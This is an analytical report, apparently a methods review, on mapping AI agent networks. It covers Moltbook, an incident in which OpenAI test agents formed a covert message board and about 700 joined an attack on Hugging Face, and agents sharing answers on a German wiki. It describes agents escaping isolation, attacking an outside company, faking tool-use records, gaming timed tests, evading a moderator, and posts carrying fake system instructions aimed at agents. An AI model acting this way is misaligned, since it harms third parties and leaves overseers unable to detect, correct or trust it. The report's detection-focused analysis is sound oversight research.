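Path lengths also differ. Holtz found an average of 2.91 steps between agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.39 steps among 22,021 agents, using data from 4 February. A few mass commenters can produce short paths, so short paths don't show that news could cross the population quickly. If one account comments on 10,000 agents' posts, all 10,000 are within two steps of each other. But information travels between them through that account only if it passes on what it reads, and a script that posts the same advertisement everywhere does not.

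### Comparison with human networks

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compared a network of 17,417 agents with published human networks. Moltbook had about as many edges as a human network of its size would. But highly connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, and an agent's contacts were unusually likely to be in contact with each other. Both patterns were stronger than in a null model that shuffled the edges but kept each agent's number of contacts, so they were not simply a result of some agents having more contacts than others.

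Hou and Ji found that connected groups of three agents, including triangles, were rarer than in the null model. This is puzzling because more clustering should mean more triangles if degrees are fixed. The conflict may arise because they counted these groups in a random sample of 5,000 agents.

Some differences from human behaviour lasted beyond the launch. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets about six times as many, according to De Marzo and colleagues. Discussions also grew wider but hardly any deeper. Even among those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three. Other early patterns faded, including the power law that first described the number of comments per post.

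Agents on Moltbook showed little sign of teamwork. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched 60,045 technical threads and found 164 in which at least three agents had worked on a problem for half an hour or more. Only 11 of the 164 threads reached the passing score for quality, and on average the 164 scored well below similar threads by single agents. However, the groups may have had harder problems, and the score mostly rewarded working code, which a useful discussion doesn't have to contain.

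The same agents might have formed a different network with a different feed, so low reciprocity and short threads don't necessarily mean the agents were incapable of conversation. An agent that runs every four hours and sees a feed of new posts has little chance to continue yesterday's exchange. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, most of which were probably new.

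### What happens when the hubs are removed

Sodano and colleagues removed agents from their network and measured the largest group that remained connected, as a share of its original size:

| Agents removed | At random | Those who received comments from the most agents | Those who commented on the most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

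The network depended more on its active commenters than on its most popular authors to stay connected. This suggests that a platform could slow the spread of a harmful message by restricting a few accounts. But Sodano and colleagues don't describe removing spam, and one account in their data had made more than 120,000 comments. Some agents may have been connected to the rest only because a spammer had commented on their posts. Removing the spammer would then break up the measured network without interrupting any real communication.

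De Marzo and colleagues set aside 33,578 posts that spammers had flooded with comments. These were 0.8% of posts but had about half of all the comments collected. The researchers also warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely, because a scale-free network has no epidemic threshold. Their data doesn't establish this, and Sodano and colleagues found that the network was not strictly scale-free.

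### Do shared phrases show contagion?

Yee and Koh tried to reconstruct how ideas spread among 90,704 agents between 28 January and 20 February. They searched for sequences of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post containing each sequence as its source and later posts as adoptions. This gave 10,323 cascades, with about 8.6 million adoptions in total.

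They then tested whether the spread looked like simple contagion or complex contagion, which needs reinforcement. Their model estimates the probability p that an agent adopts a phrase after e exposures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4.88 + 0.328e − 0.0074e²

The last term is negative, so Yee and Koh conclude that adoption follows neither pattern and instead "saturates", with each exposure adding less than the one before. But that describes the logarithm on the left of the equation, not the probability itself. If e is a plain count, the formula gives these probabilities:

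| Exposures | Probability of adoption | Increase since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | |
| 5 | 3.2% | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 8.8% | 5.6 points |
| 15 | 16.5% | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 21.8% | 5.3 points |

In one model, each exposure to a phrase increases an agent's likelihood of adopting it by more than the previous one did, until about the twelfth. This pattern is consistent with complex contagion. But another model, which estimates how soon agents adopt a phrase, associates each exposure with a 47% lower rate of adoption, possibly because exposures accumulate as a phrase gets older and agents lose interest in it. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing sentinels.

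A more basic problem is that a shared phrase doesn't prove that agents copied it from each other. Holtz found "my human", meaning the agent's owner, in about 9.4% of messages, and suggested that it had become a cultural norm. Li traced it to Moltbook's instruction file for agents, which included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents could have picked up the phrase from this file without reading each other's posts. Yee and Koh's method would still count the first agent that used it as the source of a cascade.

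Agents built on the same model also tend to choose similar words, and the archive doesn't record which model each agent used. Yee and Koh had no null model for phrases that arise independently. A researcher could build one by giving agents the same models and instruction files but no access to the site, then counting how often they produced each phrase. A long, arbitrary sequence, such as a cryptocurrency wallet address, is very unlikely to arise twice by chance. But one person may have posted it from many accounts, so its repetition doesn't prove that one agent influenced another.

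### Harmful posts and spam campaigns

The security company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. *When Agents Talk*, its report on the results, gives the share that was toxic, manipulative or malicious as 18.28%. Most of this was not an attack on anyone's computer:

| Category | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 12.88% |
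| Toxic, such as insults or hate speech | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not assigned to a category | 0.22% |

The malicious share is the most reliable, because a security expert reviewed those posts. The manipulative category caused the most disagreement when people checked a sample, and *When Agents Talk* warns that it may include too many posts. Malicious posts often appeared in ordinary technical discussions. One offered a new skill, with instructions for agents to download a file into the folder they load skills from. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed such posts.

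Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, ran both of the coordinated campaigns that 10a Labs identified, and probably had the same operator. On 31 January they published 5,295 copies of a message that included the words "No more humans", 4,999 of them within one minute. Another 1,884 posts contained fake system instructions meant to make agents upvote and follow. If the classifier flagged all 7,179 posts, these two accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful content, and the harmful share without them would have been 15.6%.

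Counting posts per minute was enough to find these campaigns. A reply network could easily have missed them, because a post creates no edge until another agent comments on it. In early February, Moltbook added a test to verify agents, but people could solve it by hand or with a language model and keep posting through scripts.

### Which posts came from people?

Some of Moltbook's most famous posts announced that agents were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Li argues that people were behind most of this. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that posts when a person tells it to will post at irregular times. Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1,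 while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours give well above 1.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Only 17.6% of accounts had that many posts, so the method could not classify the other 82.4%.

The test can also misclassify an autonomous agent as human-influenced. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only a quarter of the time, at random, would score about 0.87, which counts as unclear. Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach, which Li says lasted 44 hours, causes a bigger problem. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 20 times after it, would have 38 intervals of four hours and one of 48. It would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing only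 intervals under one second.

Li uses the same shutdown to validate the test. All agents needed new login tokens afterwards, and irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Li takes this as evidence that people were operating the irregular accounts. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after it, which made the account look irregular. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall rate of 36.9%, although the main results put that rate at 54.8%. Another passage reports instead that regular agents came back first. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because the methods section gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

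None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with an account classed as autonomous. This is limited evidence, because the test could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Li's broader warning is still well supported. Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public, and the news site 404 Media reported that this let anyone post as any agent. Li also found four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Researchers therefore can't assume that a Moltbook post shows what an agent would do by itself, although nobody has a reliable figure for how many posts people wrote or requested.

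### What an outside observer could learn

Analysts could use the public record to find the accounts that dominated the site, and could often tell from timestamps which of them worked together. The public record also listed an owner's Twitter account for many agents, so analysts could group agents by owner. But 31% of those owner accounts had no followers, and one person could have created many of them.

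The reply network couldn't show whether an agent or a person wrote a post, or which instructions the agent had received. It also missed any influence that didn't produce a reply. If an agent read a malicious post, ran the command in it and wrote nothing, the public data would contain no edge between the agent and the post's author. Moltbook's servers might have recorded that the agent requested the post, but only the agent's computer would show that it ran the command.

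## The 2026 message board among OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had the agents' instructions, their reasoning and a record of what they did elsewhere, all of which are missing from Moltbook's public record.

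OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day, after two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

### How isolated agents came into contact

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Each agent had its own closed environment with no direct internet access, but they all installed software from the same package server. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages.

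OpenAI's agents had done this before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from that to improvised channels. Training then sometimes reinforced their use of these channels.

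OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July after a security incident, which erased the messages. Testing resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. At about 23:00 an agent that had an impossible task and was unaware of the first board started a second, which became the main one. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

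Turning the board into a network took a lot of work. The main board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. METR reduced them to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. An analyst who drew an edge for every entry would have mistaken the agents that sent the largest files for the most influential. Only about 24,800 messages clearly named a sender or recipient, although METR's strict rule probably missed many others. For the rest, an analyst would need to know who read each message to draw an edge.

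METR therefore searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, to find out which agents had written and read each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, it found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely writer of six more. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours, enough to reverse the order of two events.

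### How the board grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The number of agents doubled about every half hour at first, but at the later rate it would have taken almost six hours to double. The number then jumped when OpenAI launched new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

Those jumps would badly mislead anyone estimating the reproduction number (R) from the curve. A crude method divides the number of agents that join in one period by the number that joined in the period before, which assumes that the earlier group recruited the later one. Suppose 5% of agents find a board by themselves on the day they start. If a company launches 1,000 agents on Monday and 4,000 on Tuesday, 50 will join on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. The crude estimate of R is 4, although no agent has recruited another. Dividing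 the number that join by the number launched gives 5% on both days, with no sign of spread.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Someone looking at a chart of activity could have mistaken this for an outbreak dying out.

A better method would follow each batch separately and calculate, for every hour after launch, what share of the agents not yet on the board joined it. If that share rose as the board became busier, the messages were probably drawing agents in. Nobody can do this with the published figures. OpenAI redacted some of the numbers, so METR says only that the tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% reached the board.

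Even a careful estimate of R would describe a message board poorly. Messages on the board spread more like disease from a contaminated well than disease passed from patient to patient, since one message could reach hundreds of agents, including some that started after its writer had stopped.

### Common cause or contagion

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Such tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had. This is strong evidence of a common cause, namely that agents with impossible tasks kept looking for another way to pass, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

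Time may explain part of the gap, because an agent that solves its task can stop before it finds the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part. Extra time would also be a common cause of participation rather than evidence of contagion.

The server's replacement was an accidental experiment. It wiped the messages and cut every connection, yet agents had started two new boards within about 26 hours of the first runs in METR's data. This suggests that they still had a reason to write messages. However, the research model had trained while the earlier boards existed and may have learned the habit from them.

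Impossible tasks can explain why agents came to the board, but the posts there are a much better explanation for why so many joined the attack on the morning of 11 July. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Then one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined. Their tasks had not changed that morning, so the tasks can't explain why so many joined then. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives 533 as the number of attackers, but that figure counts every agent in this group, whether or not it joined.

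Few of these agents were following direct orders. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, and only 25 as having received an assignment or taking a share of divided work. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, a map with edges only for orders would have left out about three-quarters of the agents that joined that hour.

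Some habits on the board arose independently and then spread. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently hadn't seen the first one's mailbox. About eight hours after that, another agent's mailbox appeared. Within minutes, a different agent looked at that mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made its own. From timestamps alone, it would have looked as if each agent had copied the one before.

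On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, an agent began signing its messages cryptographically. Within two hours and 20 minutes, 19 agents had posted keys for checking their signatures. At least one was copying the first agent, but the others may have been reacting to the same incident.

### Who gave out the work

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave its notes to the newcomer, which became the board's main coordinator. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

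Agents that received assignments from the coordinator often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to the coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. A monitor that counted only direct contacts would have underestimated the coordinator's reach.

The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other agents took over. It sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of the main organisers. A monitor that identified it on 9 July and watched only that agent would have missed the agents that had taken over by 11 July.

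METR identified 11 agents as the most important organisers of the attack. All 11 had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence that removing hubs ends an attack. By 13 July, another agent was coordinating much of the remaining activity.

Agents with identical tasks formed teams, which community detection might well have found. But the largest projects, including the attack on Hugging Face, brought together agents with many different tasks, so the teams would have been a poor guide to which agents were attacking.

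Agents also restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

### The warnings

Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI detected signs of trouble on three dates before the attack. Neither investigation tested a network monitor, so the last column below is an inference from the published timeline.

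| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Possible network signal (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using an early board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued | Agents reading notes left by other agents, from 13 May |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop | Two-way exchanges between agents, from 17 June |
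| 5 July | An alert followed a server crash caused by heavy agent activity | Staff replaced the server, and testing resumed on 7 July | A surge in traffic, then new contacts on the replacement server from 8 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests that day | Agents in a new test using material that earlier agents had left behind |

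The alert on 19 July came eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. The alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two attacks the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

Contact should have been easier to detect here than in most populations. These agents weren't supposed to communicate, so the expected number of edges was zero. A monitor would have needed only a rule that raised an alarm when one agent read something another had written, without community detection or shuffled data. On the replacement server, such a rule could have raised an alarm on 8 July, about two and a half days before the first data left Hugging Face.

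The rule would have had to exclude ordinary software, since thousands of agents may install the same package without communicating. It would also have required identifying individual agents. Many agents shared one login for the package server until OpenAI changed this in early July, so the server's own log may not have shown which agent was which.

Simply counting entries might have worked as well. By 19 July, the part of the server that held the main board had accumulated about 18.8 million entries besides the messages. METR had the impression that fewer than 5% of these came from normal use.

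But another alarm might not have changed the outcome. Staff already knew about a message board on 27 June and let the test continue. Leech and Fraser argue that OpenAI detected the problem three times and either dismissed it or failed to escalate it. OpenAI says that when staff repaired the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or why communication between agents mattered. A map of how many agents and tests the board connected might have made the June finding harder to dismiss.

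The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates OpenAI's claim. OpenAI wrote in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which might not have prevented the attack.

### What per-agent monitoring could have caught

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which mainly checks each agent separately, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, OpenAI used such monitoring mostly on internal coding work and not on research tests like this one. The failure was therefore partly due to a lack of coverage, and a network monitor that didn't cover the tests would also have missed the board.

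The claim is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One described the package server as "a covert mailbox among agents", and others acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. OpenAI also tried a second per-agent method, in which another model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this method would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

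However, OpenAI made these judgements after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate for either method. The phrase "more than a day" also does not show whether the reasoning monitor would have raised an alarm before or after a simple rule about contact between agents would have.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which used about $400,000 in computing credits over the six days. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A monitor with the same tendency could make this mistake on hundreds of transcripts at once.

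The records may also be unreliable. METR found clear signs of small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it received. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors rely on. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from METR's transcripts.

Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending its reasoning monitors to training and testing, and wants them to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to someone on call day and night. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff should have paused the test after the finding on 27 June.

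OpenAI is also building tools to shut down whole categories of tests and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds. Its new escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents. But the published plan doesn't describe a monitor that maps contacts across the population, so staff might learn that one agent was using a board without learning how many others were.

### Later disclosures

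In a September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI described the attack as still the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models.

The same month, outside researchers found almost a million public web links in which the agents had stored pieces of code, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 items from these pieces. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face recognised the contents from its own investigation but hadn't known about this set of links.

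The researchers found the trail while investigating a separate case, in which OpenAI agents had used outside websites to share answers. Some of the agents' activity left traces on services that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled, so a monitor with complete access to both companies' logs could still have missed part of it. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's finding that most of the relevant communication took place on the main board.

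## A statistical test of coordination on a wiki used by AI agents

OpenAI agents shared answers on several websites, including DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Between May and early July 2026, agents calling themselves OpenAI models posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, mostly on DseWiki and the rest on a few similar sites. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described the posts on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The company said it had treated such behaviour as a matter for research papers, not as a security incident.

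The agents were answering timed research questions, some with only 13 seconds to answer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explains that later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so one agent's post could be the answer another needed. On 16 June, for example, an agent posted 20,369 as the answer for Nevada. Another then wrote that it had received the Nevada question with a 30-second limit and answered 20,369 instantly. Other agents tried to predict which questions would come next.

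A volunteer moderator was the first to notice the agents, on 2 June, nine days after they began posting on DseWiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so the new pages were easy to spot, and the moderator began deleting them by hand. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, except for a brief return in early July. The Collective found the posts only in late August.

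On such a quiet site, a count of edits would have been enough to raise an alarm. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tried to answer the harder question of how much the agents had coordinated. The Collective's public data contains 4,579 pages, 14,591 revisions (saved edits) and 3,103 labelled identities, but covers only part of the 18,000 posts.

### A test that could give only one answer

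If agents coordinate by working on the same pages, revisions made to a page close together in time should come from different agents more often than chance would predict. Murtuza counted the pairs of such revisions that were by different agents, then used a permutation test to compare this count with the counts from 2,000 copies of the data in which the agents' names had been shuffled among the revisions.

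The first version of the test found 2,286,667 pairs, all by different agents, with a p-value of 0.0005. But the program had removed all pairs by a single agent before the test began. An analyst can easily make this mistake by reusing a list of pairs made for drawing a network, which needs only links between different agents.

A log of four edits is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose agents K and L each edit a page twice, in the order K, K, L, L, with 40 minutes between edits. If two edits count as a pair when they are at most an hour apart, the log has three pairs: the first and second edits, the second and third, and the third and fourth. Only the second and third edits are by different agents, so the faulty test keeps that pair and discards the other two. The names can appear in six possible orders:

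| Order of names | Correct test: pairs by different agents, out of 3 | Faulty test: pairs by different agents, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| K, K, L, L (the real log) | 1 | 1 |
| K, L, K, L | 3 | 1 |
| K, L, L, K | 2 | 0 |
| L, K, K, L | 2 | 0 |
| L, K, L, K | 3 | 1 |
| L, L, K, K | 1 | 1 |

The real log has the lowest score that any order can produce in the correct test, because K and L mostly did not alternate, but the highest possible score in the faulty test. If K and L had taken turns, the faulty test would have kept all three pairs, and 100% of them would again have been by different agents.

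With only four edits, several shuffles tie with the real log. With more than two million pairs, almost any shuffle puts the same name on both halves of at least one pair and so scores below the real data. None of the 2,000 shuffles then matches the real data, and the p-value is (0 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), or 0.0005. Running 20,000 shuffles would have given 0.00005, so the p-value depended on how many shuffles Murtuza ran and not on what the agents did.

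Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs by different agents equaled the total number of pairs. The error would have been easy to miss, since the Collective had already concluded from reading the posts that the agents were coordinating.

### Labels, data links and the front page

The first program also gave each revision only one label, the first that fitted from an ordered list. "Coordination" came early in the list, although it meant only that a different agent had made the previous edit to the page within the past 24 hours. This was true of 62% of revisions, which left fewer for the labels further down. Four rarer behaviours, including recreating deleted pages, had a count of zero. Murtuza fixed this by letting a revision have several labels.

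A search for messages between agents went wrong in a different way. It looked for general words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 communicative revisions out of 13,692. The count stayed at 33 after Murtuza added 3,175 revisions that the program had wrongly left out, including those to the wiki's front page, where agents had posted many messages. Murtuza then read a sample of posts and found that the agents used words such as "relay", "cohort", "confirmed" and "timer". A new search using this vocabulary found 4,320 communicative revisions, or 31.6%.

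Murtuza checked 132 of these, and all contained at least one of the more reliable terms. That is some evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show how many messages it still misses. An agent could also write "confirmed" in a note to itself.

Broken links between the data files hid other behaviour. One file added a prefix to page names and another didn't, so none of the 5,217 records of deletions matched a page's history. Correcting the names matched 3,969 of them. The program had also dropped agents with few edits before looking for recreated pages, which excluded many of those most likely to have appeared once, restored a page and left. Murtuza eventually found a field that linked 62 revisions directly to the deletions they had undone. The revisions came from 53 names, and the same moderator had made all the deletions.

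A few busy pages can also dominate the results, just as one popular manual can fill a map of shared files with meaningless edges. The front page had 2,327 revisions from 342 agents. Including it and seven other general pages would have raised the number of pairs in the main test from 27,162 to 556,513.

Murtuza at first removed these pages from the whole study. This also removed the agents' most visible dispute with the moderator, who restored the front page at least nine times after the agents overwrote it. The final version leaves the eight pages out of the test on pairs but keeps them in the counts of messages and other behaviour.

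### The corrected result

The main corrected test covers 606 agents with at least five edits each. Of its 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) were by different agents. This high share doesn't by itself show coordination, because two edits chosen at random from 606 agents will nearly always be by different agents. If all the agents had been equally active, chance would have produced only about 41 pairs by the same agent, but the data has 3,110.

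Murtuza found the opposite of the first result. Agents returned to pages they had recently edited much more often than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001). The direction was the same whether the test included agents with at least one, three, five or ten edits. The p-value is again the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles, this time in a two-sided test, so it gives little information about the size of the effect.

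The test had very little chance of detecting coordination. Even if no agent had edited the same page twice within a day, the number of pairs by different agents would have been only about 41 above chance. A small amount of ordinary editing, such as an agent correcting its own page, would cancel out that excess. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power to detect coordination when there are so many agents.

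The null model probably exaggerates the clustering too, because it doesn't account for when each agent was running. The agents worked on short, timed tasks, so many may have run for only a few minutes or hours, but the shuffling can spread an agent's name across six weeks and 2,647 pages. Shuffling names only among edits made at about the same time would be a fairer comparison, though the results might still show clustering.

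### What the edits leave out

The corrected result is compatible with the posts, in which agents were plainly passing answers to one another. Suppose agent K posts an answer and then corrects the page four times, and agent L reads the page and uses the answer without editing anything. K's five edits produce ten pairs by the same agent. L doesn't appear in the data, because the public dataset records saves and deletions but not who read each page. Helping another agent in this way therefore adds to the test's evidence against coordination.

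Conversely, the "coordination" label applies to two agents that each add a list of links to a page, even if neither has read the other's list.

The backup pages are another example. On 19 June, an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It told other agents where to look if its page disappeared, and agents began making copies with names that started with "ZZZ". A new page with one author creates no link between agents in a map of shared edits, but the text of the original page shows that the copy was part of a common plan.

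A map of edits may also lead a monitor to watch the wrong agents. Murtuza grouped the agents by behaviour, though the division between the groups was only moderately clear. The smaller group made more edits and had far more connections, but the larger group had a much higher rate of messages. A monitor that chose its sentinels by number of connections would have concentrated on the smaller group, whose agents were less likely to be passing on answers.

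Murtuza also found that pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza takes this as a sign that deleting a page usually discouraged further work on it. But somebody has to create a page before a moderator can delete it, which guarantees some earlier activity. According to Business Today (2026), the agents also stopped almost completely on 22 June, while the moderator's clean-up continued for another five weeks. Edits would therefore have fallen after many of the deletions even if the deletions had no effect. Counting edits to the deleted page also misses any copies that the agents made elsewhere. A better test would compare deleted pages with similar pages that the moderator hadn't yet reached.

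Searching the text also has limits. Murtuza learned the agents' vocabulary from their posts, after the Collective had explained what they were doing. A monitor working in May would not have known to search for "relay" or "cohort", and agents that wanted to hide could have chosen other words. But there were fewer than 15,000 revisions, so a monitor could have used a language model to read them all and look for answers passed between agents, whatever words they used.

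### Names that may not match agents

Murtuza counts each name as one agent throughout, but the agents chose their own names. If one agent posts under two names, its edits to its own page look like coordination between two agents. If several agents use the same name, their exchanges look like one agent editing alone. Many copies of a model could easily choose similar names independently. Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

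If several agents shared a name, the data would show the same pattern as the corrected result, with many edits close together in time that appear to come from one agent. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often agents shared names, because the public data includes partial network addresses for only five agents, too few to check which names belonged together. OpenAI might be able to match each post to the agent that wrote it using its logs.

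Murtuza's permutation test is also simpler than the quadratic assignment procedure, which shuffles agents while keeping each one's connections together. Murtuza recommends that procedure for future work. It would account better for very active agents, but it wouldn't correct the names or show who read what. Murtuza was the only author and found several serious errors in the first analysis, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the work from the original files. The data and code are public.

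Such agents also met on other sites. Within hours of the Collective's report, an independent researcher was sharing sites that it hadn't mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). An agent that appears to have worked alone on DseWiki may therefore have been exchanging answers elsewhere.

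## Who can see the network, and what missing data does

DseWiki's moderator could delete the agents' pages, but only OpenAI's logs might have shown which agents wrote them. Different organisations usually hold different parts of the record, and each can stop only part of the activity.

### What each observer sees

| Observer | Agents | Contacts | Content | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
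| Company running its own agents | All its own | Those among its agents, and its side of outside contacts | Messages, files and often reasoning | Its own agents |
| Platform shared by several companies | Every account on it | Those made through it | Whatever passes through it | Accounts, transactions or the whole platform |
| Model provider | Accounts and sessions using its models | Only those that show up in model inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Access to its models |
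| Cloud provider | Rented machines, which may each run many agents | Traffic between machines | Usually little beyond volume | The machines |
| Payment provider | Agents that buy something | Buyer to seller | Amounts and sellers | Payments |
| Regulator | Those that firms must report | Those in the reports | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it order |

A company that runs all its agents can draw the most complete map of the network. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises companies to record, during normal operation, message rates, response times, errors between each pair of agents and changes in which agents communicate, then set alerts for unusual values. The guidance includes no test results, so it doesn't show whether the method works. Normal values may be hard to establish, since Destefanis and Aste found that message counts grew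 at very different rates in two sets of runs with identical prompts.

A company's own records can also be wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that agents learned to fake records of their tool use during the attack on Hugging Face, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. A map built from those transcripts could include contacts that never happened and leave out real ones.

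Model providers have a different blind spot, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the observability gap. A provider can see which account called its model but not what the agent then did in the outside world. The victim sees the agent's actions but can't tell which account was behind them. Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed part of the July attack, and connected the parts only when their investigations met.

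Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police, place a distinctive reference code where the agent will read it. The model provider then searches its logs for that code within a short period. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. It traces one known agent at a time, so it wouldn't produce a map of the network, and it doesn't cover models that operators run on their own machines.

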